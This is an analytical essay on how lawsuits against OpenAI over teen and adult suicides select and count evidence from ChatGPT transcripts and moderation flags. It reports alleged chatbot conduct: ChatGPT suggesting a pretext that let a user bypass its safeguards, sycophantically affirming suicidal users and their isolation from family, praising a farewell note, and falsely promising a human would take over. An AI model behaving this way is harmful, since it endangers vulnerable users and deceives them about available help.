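Elsewhere the complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT referred Adam to help several times. It says ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" when he asked about methods. It quotes five messages in which he said he was about to kill himself, and concedes that ChatGPT answered each with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" before continuing to talk. After the third attempt, ChatGPT warned him that he could be in serious medical danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice and again suggested he see someone. A later paragraph, about the failure to warn parents, lists crisis hotline information among the product's "surface-level safety responses".

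The lawyers quote the harmful replies at length but never quote a referral to a crisis line. In one exchange, set out like a script, they replace ChatGPT's reply with a half-line note in brackets that it resisted at first and provided crisis resources. Adam then gave a pretext that ChatGPT had suggested shortly before, and ChatGPT answered his question. The lawyers quote that answer, so a reader who skims the dialogue will remember the failure rather than the refusal.

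The lawyers have a reasonable argument for treating the referrals as unimportant. A hotline number does little good if the chatbot then supplies what the user asked for, and they argue that the referrals also gave a false impression of safety. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its safeguards. The post doesn't mention Adam, but it makes the pattern in the complaint more believable.

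Fortune (2025) summarized the allegations as saying that ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not. The complaint doesn't count how often each happened, and OpenAI later gave its own figure of more than 100 referrals. The lawyers also claim that ChatGPT "never refused a request", but the complaint contradicts this by quoting both the bracketed refusal and another in which ChatGPT declined to make Adam a picture of a public figure.

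### Quotation, description and inference

A complaint mixes quotes from the chat log with the lawyers' account of the log and their theory of why the company built the product that way. The second paragraph of the Raine complaint contains all three. The lawyers write that when Adam shared his feeling that life was meaningless, ChatGPT "responded with affirming messages to keep Adam engaged". They then quote the reply about his mindset and conclude that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed".

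| Words in the paragraph | Kind of statement | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "makes sense in its own dark way" | Quotation from the log | The original message and those around it |
| "affirming messages" | The lawyers' description of the log | A reading of the whole exchange |
| "to keep Adam engaged" and "functioning exactly as designed" | Inference about motive and design | OpenAI's training records, internal messages and testimony |

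The "dark way" quotation is probably accurate, but the lawyers' description of the exchange as "affirming" is less certain. They later recount a conversation about life having no meaning, in which ChatGPT named two schools of philosophy and asked Adam what mattered to him. That account doesn't include the "dark way" line, which may come from the same conversation or a different one, so nobody outside the case can tell whether "affirming" is a fair description.

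The log alone can't show why ChatGPT offered to keep listening. The system could have been built to lengthen sessions, as the lawyers claim, or trained to comfort people in distress. In an August post, OpenAI said its goal "isn't to hold people's attention", but that statement is partisan too. As evidence about the design, the lawyers report that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test when OpenAI gave it single prompts, and 73.5 percent when the company used conversations of several turns. These results don't show whether OpenAI wanted to keep Adam talking, but they support the lawyers' claim that the safeguards weakened as chats grew longer. Harder test questions could also have lowered the score.

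Some of the complaint's descriptions don't match the quotations that follow. The lawyers say that in an exchange from March, ChatGPT was "offering guidance and encouragement" to a suicidal boy. In the quoted lines, ChatGPT identifies his thoughts as suicidal ideation and tells him that the part of him that hesitates "is worth listening to". ChatGPT could have done far more, but these lines encourage him to live.

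The complaint also gives two different orders of events for the last night. In the introduction, Adam sends his photograph and asks a question that makes its purpose plain, and ChatGPT answers and offers to improve what he has made. In the fuller version later in the complaint, ChatGPT makes that offer before he asks the question, and its answer includes a qualification that the introduction cut. The fuller version is still very bad for OpenAI, because Adam then states his purpose outright, and ChatGPT replies that it knows what he is asking and goes on discussing it. But anyone who quotes the introduction repeats a sequence that the lawyers' own transcript contradicts.

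### The counts and who made them

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, which the complaint describes as "six times more often". The complaint also counts 377 messages flagged for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems "tracked" all this "in real-time". The suit had only just begun, so they had no internal records from discovery, and they don't explain who did the counting. Most likely someone on the family's side counted words in the log and ran the messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier the company offers free to outside developers. The lawyers cite that tool in the complaint as the source of one score. According to Currier, the family's lawyers also gave The Washington Post an analysis of Adam's account.

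If that is how they got the figures, the flags show what OpenAI's technology could detect in Adam's messages, not what its systems recorded while he was alive. The complaint uses the conditional in places, such as when it says an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. Only OpenAI's records can show whether the company ran such an analysis in early 2025.

One of the family's lawyers described the counts of 213 and 1,275 as uses of the word "suicide", according to NDTV's *16-Year-Old's Family Alleges ChatGPT Led To Teen's Death By Suicide*. A word count can't distinguish a reply that encourages suicide from one that discourages it. The American helpline is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so every referral that used its full name would have added to ChatGPT's total. ChatGPT also tends to write much longer messages than its users. If it wrote ten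 words for each of Adam's, it used "suicide" less often per word than he did. The sixfold difference therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT kept raising the subject, although the quoted replies show that it discussed suicide at length when he raised it.

### How a message gets a flag

A moderation flag is an automatic classifier's mark that a message may contain a certain kind of content. OpenAI trained its classifier on examples that included text labeled by experts, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The classifier scores each text or image from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and flags the message if a score is high enough.

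Three of the categories in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, concern self-harm. The first covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm; the second, statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to; and the third, encouragement and instructions. The complaint doesn't divide its 377 flags among these categories, so the total could combine Adam's cries for help with dangerous replies from ChatGPT. The lawyers call the flagged items "messages" in one passage and "Adam's messages" in another, so it's unclear whether the total includes ChatGPT's replies. If it does, some of the flagged replies may be attempts to help him, since the guide warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

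The score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in a category. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. OpenAI used to tell developers in its documentation not to read the scores as probabilities, according to a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In September 2024, the company said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten messages that score 90% belong in the category.

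A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 percent chance that the writer will harm himself. BOOM's report on the case, *A Deadly Companion*, makes this mistake when it describes 181 messages as carrying "over 50% risk". A factual sentence about self-harm could score high, and a calm goodbye could score near zero even if it is the most urgent message in the log.

More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or lower. The classifier can flag content that it rates as probably harmless. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that an image was flagged for violence with a score of 0.35. A low threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The 23 messages above 90% are therefore better evidence than the full 377 that the classifier detected content about self-harm.

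The lawyers say that the classifier detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy", which they attribute to OpenAI documentation they don't name. Even if the figure is right, accuracy is a poor measure for rare content. If two messages in every thousand concern self-harm, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. OpenAI's 2026 information sheet instead measures how well a classifier finds the rare cases without raising many false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and the three self-harm categories score between 0.67 and 0.84 on text. The two measures can't be compared directly, but the second gives a more cautious picture of the tool.

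The complaint also reports that the classifier scored Adam's last photograph 0% for self-harm. This fits poorly with the claim of near-perfect detection, but it helps the lawyers argue that months of earlier messages should have raised the alarm even if the classifier misread one image. Their strongest example may not need a classifier, since they allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline".

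### The missing total

The complaint doesn't state how many messages Adam and ChatGPT exchanged, so readers can't calculate what share of the conversation was about suicide or what share of the messages the classifier flagged. It says that there were "thousands of chats", that they eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, and that 67 percent of his conversations included mental health themes. These figures suggest a very large log. If they had exchanged 650 messages every day for a week in April, 20 flags would be less than half a percent of that week's messages. The true share was probably higher, because 650 appears to be close to the peak.

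The missing total also makes the rise in flags harder to interpret. The family's *First Amended Complaint* says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The flags may have risen because he was chatting more, while the share of what he wrote that was about self-harm stayed fairly steady. That would weaken the lawyers' claim that the flags show an unmistakable escalation, though his reports of repeated attempts show escalation even without statistics.

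News reports sometimes turned the counts into claims the complaint doesn't make. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide from Adam, which merges the word count with the moderation flags. WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, divided ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions by the number of days and reported more than eight "responses about suicide" a day. The number of responses must have been lower, because a single response can use the word several times.

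The total matters little to whether OpenAI should have noticed Adam, because a teenager who reports four suicide attempts in two weeks needs help however much else he writes. Adam's father also found conversations about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. To judge how ChatGPT usually responded when Adam mentioned suicide, a reader would need to see every such reply, sorted by whether it urged him to get help, agreed with him or gave him what he asked for. The lawyers appear to have had the messages they needed to count the replies this way, but the complaint doesn't include such a count.

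## Raine v. OpenAI: how each side selects from the same transcript

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine family's suit on 25 November 2025. The company called Adam's death a tragedy and said that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The parents' lawyers had quoted from the same conversations in their August complaint.

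At first, few outsiders could read OpenAI's answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reported that Bloomberg and NBC News had quoted the filing without linking to it, and that it was not yet on the court's website. Many later accounts rely on those two reports. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) attached the document for subscribers, but its summary gives the wrong year for Adam's death.

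### OpenAI's four points and the family's replies

OpenAI's best-known claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". That count would include suggestions that he talk to a relative as well as referrals to hotlines. The family's lawyers do not deny that ChatGPT referred him to help, and their complaint concedes several referrals. One of the lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, stresses how the conversations ended. He told Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and "gave him a last pep talk". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that works on children's online safety, told the same reporter that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement. OpenAI's figure can't be used to rebut that objection because it gives only the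 number of referrals.

The company's answer also pointed to Adam's history, saying he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that he said they began at age 11. He also allegedly wrote that he had increased his dose of a medication and that it had made him suicidal. OpenAI says that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". He did not dispute these details one by one in the remarks quoted by the press.

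All of this rests on what Adam typed. The log can show that he described years of suicidal thoughts, but confirming them would take medical records and witnesses. OpenAI's lawyers allowed for this by writing of cries for help "which he said were ignored". Even if his account is accurate in every detail, it may not clear the company, because a California jury can hold a defendant responsible for a death if its conduct was a substantial factor, and an illness can be another factor.

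The claim about ignored cries for help also overlaps with the complaint, because both involve the March exchange about the injury Adam had tried to let his mother see. The family's lawyers quote the chatbot's reply as evidence that it was taking the place of the people around him, but a defense lawyer could quote Adam's message as evidence that those people missed the signs.

OpenAI's third argument, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, is that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to bypass the warnings. The complaint's allegation that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext he used is a strong reply. An opinion column in TribLive makes the same point, using the complaint's excerpts. The Irish Times' *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (2025) quotes ChatGPT as writing "I know what you're asking" in the last conversation.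 If the quotation is accurate, a disguise does not explain that reply, even if Adam had hidden his intentions in earlier chats.

Finally, OpenAI said that Adam broke its terms of use. Gizmodo lists three rules that the company cited: he needed a parent's permission, he could not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and he could not bypass its safety measures. Thubron adds that users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of factual information. Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family's *First Amended Complaint* makes that reply more specific by alleging that OpenAI's guidelines once required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that the company replaced this with an instruction to stay in them five days before it launched GPT-4o.

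The terms are a weak defense to the design claims. Misuse usually helps a product's maker only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI's answer lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of Adam's death. But OpenAI says on its website that it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves toward help, as Tuquero reports, so it expected some users to be suicidal. The rule about parental permission is a little stronger because it concerns who should have been using ChatGPT. But California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and the rule does little if the company never checks a user's age.

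Headlines about "misuse" also made OpenAI's answer sound more definite than it was. In the quoted passage, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Defense lawyers plead long lists like this because they risk losing any defense they leave out. The "and/or" means OpenAI had not committed to proving any particular item.

### The transcript under seal

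OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the day it filed its answer. The statement said that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that the answer supplied that context. It also said that OpenAI had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), the answer also included extracts from the logs. Both sides had therefore chosen which parts of the chats to present, and the public could not check either selection against the sealed transcripts.

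OpenAI had a decent reason to ask the court to seal the chats. They contain a dead boy's thoughts about his family and friends, who never agreed to appear in a lawsuit. If the company had published them, critics could fairly have accused it of exposing a child to win a case. But the seal also kept outsiders from checking OpenAI's claims about its "full reading", because they could not see how its lawyers had counted the referrals or what ChatGPT wrote after each one.

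In an update added on 17 December 2025, OpenAI said that the family "has elected to keep only a select portion of these under seal" and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice suggests that it did not fear most of the log, which makes it harder to accuse its lawyers of hiding the context. However, the update doesn't give the portion's size or subject. It could be a few pages about Adam's relatives or the passages about his history that OpenAI relies on. The judge also has the final say on sealing, whatever the parties want.

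Outsiders saw more of the log that December, but only through the family. The Raines gave PolitiFact portions of the transcripts, and their lawyers gave The Washington Post material from Adam's account. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) relays the Post's finding that ChatGPT warned against suicide 74 times and mentioned 243 times the method Adam later used.

It isn't clear who did the count. Mukesh writes that the lawyers shared the account data, while Currier's blog describes what they shared as an analysis. The Post's reporters could have made or checked the count themselves if they had the data, but if they had only an analysis, the figures are the family's, like those in the complaint. Either way, the count is the closest thing to an outside reading of the log from those first months, and it consists only of totals, without a judgment of each reply.

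The count of 74 warnings is still useful because it comes from the side with no reason to exaggerate it. That makes it hard to doubt that ChatGPT urged Adam toward safety dozens of times, which a reader of the complaint would not guess from its quotations. OpenAI's count is higher, but the two don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI also counted suggestions to talk to trusted people, and whoever made the other count may not have classed some of those as warnings.

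### Working through the counts

According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, a ratio of almost exactly six. An Irish Times column repeated that ratio just after acknowledging that ChatGPT frequently pointed him to crisis resources. The column did not mention that these two facts overlap. The 988 lifeline has "suicide" in its name, so a referral that gives the full name also mentions suicide.

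The table estimates how many of the 1,275 mentions of suicide could come from referrals, assuming there were 100 of them. A referral that gives the helpline's full name uses the word "suicide" once. One that also begins by acknowledging that the user is thinking about suicide uses it twice, and a longer one might use it three times.

| Assumed mentions per referral | Mentions in 100 referrals | Share of ChatGPT's 1,275 | Ratio to Adam's 213 without them |
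|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 16% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 300 | 24% | 4.6 |

On these assumptions, referrals account for between a twelfth and a quarter of ChatGPT's mentions. Excluding them would bring ChatGPT's total down to Adam's only if each referral contained more than ten mentions. OpenAI's claim therefore explains some of the sixfold difference, but not all of it.

The true share could fall outside the table. It would be lower if some referrals, such as a suggestion that Adam talk to his brother, didn't use the word. It could be higher because OpenAI said "more than" 100, and because a reply that contains a referral may spend several paragraphs urging the user to stay alive. If those replies averaged five mentions each, they would account for 39 percent of mentions. The remaining mentions could come from sympathetic replies, factual answers or dangerous ones. The same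 is true of the 243 mentions of the method, since a warning may name it.

Both sides' figures can be true, because the family counted mentions of suicide and OpenAI counted recommendations to seek help. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and also discuss suicide at length in hundreds of other replies, and the published excerpts suggest that ChatGPT did both.

Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT behaved well. Judging OpenAI's number requires knowing how many times Adam wrote something that called for a referral. If each of 100 referrals answered a different message, they would cover a little under half of his 213 mentions of suicide, or about a quarter of the 377 messages that the complaint counts as flagged for self-harm. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably prefer the first comparison and the family's lawyers the second. Neither is sound, because one message can mention suicide twice,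 a desperate message may not use the word, and some of the flagged messages may be ChatGPT's own.

Even with the right denominator, a referral rate would not show what happened after each referral. If ChatGPT sent Adam to a hotline in 99 conversations and helped him plan in the hundredth, a rate of 99 percent would obscure the most important conversation. A low rate, on the other hand, would be harmless if most of the mentions of suicide came up in a discussion of a novel. To interpret any such total, a reader needs to know what unit the lawyers counted, who counted it, and how many chances there were for the behavior to occur. If a filing omits the number of chances, the total shows that the behavior occurred but not that it was typical.

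### Other ways to frame the same log

The portions of the transcript that the family gave PolitiFact show that where a quotation starts can change who seems to have originated an idea. The complaint says Adam told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and his brother, then quotes ChatGPT replying that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. This makes the idea that his brother didn't really know him seem to come from the chatbot. But according to Tuquero, Adam had just written that his brother was "friends with what I show him" and that ChatGPT knew more about him than his brother did, so ChatGPT was repeating Adam's own thought in warmer language.

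This makes the exchange evidence of sycophancy rather than of ChatGPT introducing a wedge between two brothers. ChatGPT agreed with a lonely boy's worst idea about his brother, which may be just as dangerous. The public can read only about 39 of the reply's 384 words. The rest might have encouraged him to open up to his brother, or it might have continued to agree with him.

OpenAI's total of referrals can mislead because it leaves out what ChatGPT said after each one. It would presumably count the exchange with the pretext as a success, although ChatGPT went on to answer Adam's question. When either side quotes a line, a reader can check the messages just before and after it to see whether the line still means what the filing says. If the filing paraphrases either message, or replaces it with an ellipsis or a bracketed note, the reader should treat the meaning as unsettled.

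Lawyers also arrange a log by theme. A section on isolation might put a line from March beside one from December, which can make two bad replies in a large number of chats look like a steady campaign. The complaint also gives two dates for the exchange about what Adam owed his parents, and the confusion has spread to the press. Tuquero describes a conversation on 6 April, then the exchange about his parents, and then writes that Adam was dead a day later, although he died on 11 April. Each statement may be accurate, but readers will probably get the date of one of the two conversations wrong.

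OpenAI's count of 100 referrals doesn't show when they occurred. Storyboard18 reports that, according to the filing, Adam used ChatGPT for about nine months, so the referrals would average one every two or three days, but they may have been spread unevenly. If most came in the winter and few in April, the total would support the family's argument that the safeguards weakened as the conversations grew longer, whereas if they became more frequent as Adam got worse, it would support OpenAI. The simplest check is to write the date, and if possible the time, beside every quotation or count. An undated quotation can show only that the chatbot once produced those words, so a claim that its behavior got worse, or that a reply led to a death, needs dates.

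The verbs used to describe a quotation can imply a motive that isn't in the log. Bloomberg Law quotes the complaint as alleging that ChatGPT "positioned itself" as the only confidant who understood Adam, and Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that on the last night "it pushed him along". Both phrases describe ChatGPT as if it were a person with a plan. OpenAI's lawyers write that ChatGPT "directed" Adam to help, which suggests a responsible adult taking charge, although some of those referrals may have been a stock sentence at the end of a long reply. In their account, Adam was the one who schemed, by disguising his intentions.

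A reader can test such a verb by replacing it with "wrote". "ChatGPT wrote, 'I've seen it all'" is still disturbing, but it no longer includes a claim about why the model produced those words. The same substitution works on OpenAI's account of Adam. A message that gives a false reason for a question may be an attempt to deceive the system, or Adam may have been accepting a suggestion the system had made minutes earlier.

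Quotations given in interviews can also be paraphrases. In the same interview, Wade-Scott quoted ChatGPT as telling Adam, "You don't owe your parents your survival". The court records have a similar line with different wording. People misremember lines when they speak, and this error does no great harm, but it is a good reason to take a chatbot's words from an exhibit or a filing rather than an interview.

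OpenAI presents Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts as an explanation of his death that does not involve ChatGPT, but its source for them is his conversations with ChatGPT. If he wrote in December that he had felt this way since he was 11, the system had that warning available, at least in that conversation, months before he died. The same message can therefore support OpenAI's argument on causation and weaken its defense against negligence. When a defendant cites a user's past, it matters when the chatbot received the information and whether its replies became more careful afterward.

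The family's account has the opposite tendency. The complaint traces Adam's story from geometry homework to his death, and the Irish Times headline does the same. Starting the story when he first opened ChatGPT makes the chatbot look like the source of everything that followed. A reader can test this by looking for evidence of how he was doing before then. His doctors, teachers and friends could provide some of it. His chats can't provide much, because they cover those earlier years only through what he later chose to tell the chatbot.

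## The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy organization, filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California's state courts. The two groups had brought the *Garcia* case together a year earlier. Four of the new suits concern users who died by suicide. In the other three, users allege that ChatGPT made them delusional.

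In its press release, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) described all seven users the same way. They began by asking ChatGPT for ordinary help, such as with schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance, and it then allegedly became a manipulative confidant. The similarity could come from the chatbot or from the lawyers who chose the clients and wrote the complaints, so the seven accounts may not be independent pieces of evidence.

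### The users and their logs

| User | Use of ChatGPT | Alleged behavior | State of the log | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas (died) | Schoolwork from October 2023, later personal talk | Professed love, supported his silence toward his family, encouraged his suicide | His mother got into the account; lawyers filed the last conversation | No answer by 14 November 2025; later backed coordination |
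| Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia (died) | General help | Made him dependent and gave him instructions for suicide | He deleted nearly all of it | Same |
| Joshua Enneking, 26, Florida (died) | Confided his struggles | Claimed to care about him and helped with his plan | Excerpts in the complaint | Same |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48, Oregon (died) | Early adopter who taught others to use it | Led him to believe that it was sentient | Excerpts in the complaint | Same |
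| Jacob Irwin, 30, Wisconsin | General help | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts | He can still explain it | Same |
| Hannah Madden, 32, North Carolina | General help | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts | She can still explain it | Same |
| Allan Brooks, 48, Ontario | Emails and work tasks from 2023 | Caused delusions | The New York Times has quoted from it | Same |

Enneking's age is uncertain. His lawyers give it as 26 in the press release, but in a legal memorandum eight days later they give it as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

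The three survivors describe different harms from those the families describe. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt. None of the three was new to computers or to ChatGPT. Irwin worked in cybersecurity and used to write code, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), and Brooks had used ChatGPT for almost two years before his trouble began.

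OpenAI's early response in court was procedural, and most of what the public can read about these seven users comes from the plaintiffs. In its answer in *Raine*, by contrast, the company stated how many times it claimed its chatbot had referred the user to help.

### Zane Shamblin's messages about his family

Zane Shamblin finished a master's degree in business at Texas A&M University in May 2025 and died on 25 July. His mother, Alicia, had heard of ChatGPT only as a tool for schoolwork and résumés. After his roommate suggested that his chat history might hold answers, she used his college email account to reset his ChatGPT password. This account comes from Social Media Victims Law Center's *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), an online copy of the amended complaint, to which his parents' lawyers attached the transcript of his last conversation.

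In November 2023, when Zane asked ChatGPT how it was going, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. A year later it was greeting him with jokes and deliberate misspellings. The lawyers present this as a change in the product, but one of their quotations suggests that ChatGPT was copying his style before GPT-4o. In January 2024, four months before OpenAI released that model, Zane wrote about overthinking in casual, lower-case messages. ChatGPT answered in the same style, which did no harm in that exchange, and encouraged him to see a therapist.

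The worrying replies date from the summer of 2025. Zane had not been applying for jobs and didn't want his family to know. When he described tensing up at a call from his mother, ChatGPT wrote of "the old tone, the judgment, the eggshells". The lawyers say nothing in his chat history had suggested trouble with his parents, and they reprint affectionate texts between him and his parents. If that is right, ChatGPT invented a painful family history and offered it as an explanation. But confirming that he had never complained about his parents would require searching nearly two years of chats.

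He stopped answering their calls on 4 June. On his mother's birthday he wrote that he felt guilty for not texting her, and ChatGPT replied that "you don't owe anyone your presence" just because of a date. His parents asked the police to check on him, and officers broke down his door. ChatGPT called the visit "violating". When he didn't answer a call from his father a few days later, it described this as a "power move".

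The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT convinced him to cut himself off, but they also write that he was already avoiding his family because he was worried about jobs. They report that on 4 July, when he admitted to ignoring his siblings, ChatGPT offered to help him write a short message to let them know he was alive. It also called his isolation "a lifeboat" in the same conversation.

Sycophancy could explain both replies, because each relieved the guilt he had just expressed. A plan to isolate him would not explain the offer to contact his siblings. That doesn't make the replies safe, because guilt was one of the few things still pushing him to call home, and ChatGPT kept relieving it.

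ChatGPT also made a false promise in that July conversation. It told Zane that it was "letting a human take over from here", someone with training. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy.

The lawyers call the promise a fiction, and no human appears in the exchange they quote. The source of the message is less clear, though OpenAI's records could settle it. ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence, because language models often give wrong accounts of how they work. If OpenAI staff wrote the message as a fixed script, people at the company chose to promise help that didn't exist. If the model made it up, the failure is closer to an ordinary chatbot error, though one the company should have caught.

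The complaint also includes facts that could help the defense. In August 2023, two months before his first chat, Zane told his parents that he had considered suicide in high school. A doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. He also used other AI products, and wrote in July that he was on AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. ChatGPT was one of those apps, but the lawyers do not say how much of that time he spent on it.

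### His last conversation

The transcript runs from 11:36 p.m. on 24 July to 4:11 a.m. The lawyers filed all of it, so readers can check the lawyers' excerpts. Two of those excerpts look different when read with the opening minutes.

The lawyers write that Zane began by mentioning an earlier chat about "looking into the abyss", and that ChatGPT romanticized death instead of refusing to take part. They quote most of a reply but leave out its end, in which ChatGPT asked where he was now and whether he was still staring into the abyss. ChatGPT had also asked whether he meant his real feelings or a theme in his stories, and he had said his real feelings.

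The lawyers' account and the transcript also differ on timing. The lawyers write that Zane told ChatGPT where he was and what he intended to do, and that it replied "we can post up right here for a bit". In the transcript, ChatGPT wrote those words at 11:40, before he had told it either of these things. He had written only that he was about to "jump in" to the abyss, followed by "lol", and that he wanted company while he drank.

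These details help OpenAI a little, because they make it look as if ChatGPT's first replies missed a hint. Character.AI's model apparently also missed what Sewell Setzer meant by coming home. But Zane later stated his plan outright, and according to the lawyers ChatGPT kept up the same tone for more than four hours.

He opened with "ay bro" and ChatGPT answered "yo yo what's good brodie". Over the night, by the lawyers' count, which anyone with the exhibit can check, it called him "bro" more than sixty times and "brother" twelve times, and wrote "i love you" five times. The word "bro" is harmless in itself, and ChatGPT had used the same voice when they discussed Halloween cocktails and his physique. But it was dangerous to keep that voice when the subject was his death. A friend who suddenly stops joking shows that he is frightened, and ChatGPT's style didn't allow for that change in tone.

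When Zane told ChatGPT about his farewell note, it praised the writing, replying "that's not just a send-off, that's a mission statement." ChatGPT had helped him with career goals and personal branding statements, and it seems to have treated the note as another piece of writing to encourage, like a student's cover letter.

He gave ChatGPT at least two chances to intervene. When he mentioned that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, ChatGPT answered that this "ain't failure. it's just timing". The lawyers paraphrase the reply as an explanation of why the graduation was not a good reason to stay alive. Their paraphrase goes further than the quoted words, which console him. But he was looking for a reason to live, and consolation made this one easier to give up. Later he asked, "why am i stalling?", and ChatGPT told him "this ain't stalling". A crisis counselor would have seized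 on the question, because counselors hope to find hesitation.

Between 3:54 and 4:11 a.m., Zane wrote nearly the same farewell eight times. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT answered the first two with affection and the next five with the message promising a human. One of those five replies also included the 988 crisis line number. ChatGPT answered the eighth farewell with "i love you" and "you did good".

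The lawyers correctly stress that ChatGPT mentioned 988 only once that night, but it is more telling that some part of the system apparently recognized an emergency five times in a row. Four of those messages gave him nothing he could use, and then ChatGPT became affectionate again. OpenAI could say that the system missed the danger if it had never reacted, but it seems to have detected the danger and still let the conversation go on. The company's moderation records should show when the system first flagged the chat, which could have been hours earlier.

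The transcript's heading gives 16 September as the date of the last update, nearly eight weeks after Zane died. Someone may have opened or renamed the chat after his mother got into the account, but a party who wants a jury to trust the log would need a witness to explain the date.

Lawyers' summaries can also overstate a well-documented case. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* says that ChatGPT gave Zane encouragement and then "detailed instructions" up to the moment of his death. The replies quoted in the complaint's account of that night contain encouragement but no instructions.

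### Amaurie Lacey's deleted chats

Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, died in June 2025. He had deleted nearly all of his ChatGPT conversations, according to *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations that draws on the complaints. His father's lawyers therefore had to plead the case without being able to read most of what he and ChatGPT had written.

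The complaints fill part of the gap in the evidence with what relatives noticed. Amaurie allegedly stopped using social media and, when his family asked whom he was messaging, said he was just talking to ChatGPT. Such observations can show that he spent a lot of time with the chatbot and less with other people, but not what it wrote to him, or whether the chats led him to withdraw or he turned to them because he had already withdrawn.

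The lawyers fill the rest of the gap with claims about the product. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* says that GPT-4o was designed to mirror users' emotions and respond with "affection, flattery, and empathy". The same sentence appears on the organization's page about Zane Shamblin. Readers can compare the claim with quoted messages in Zane's case, but in Amaurie's it replaces them. The claim may well be true of Amaurie, since he used the same model, but the support for it then comes from the other cases and his adds none.

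The lawyers' most serious allegation, that ChatGPT gave Amaurie instructions that he followed, is more specific. "Nearly all" leaves room for a surviving chat, and a claim this exact presumably comes from one. If so, that chat may be the strongest evidence in the case, though readers would still lack the weeks of conversation before it. The lawyers say that ChatGPT made him dependent over those weeks.

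Nobody can infer much from the deletion, because a teenager might delete chats out of shame, to protect his family, or out of habit. Copies may also survive. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the news organizations' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. If that order covered Amaurie's account, his father's lawyers could use discovery to obtain chats that the family has never seen.

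### What three literary scholars found in the excerpts

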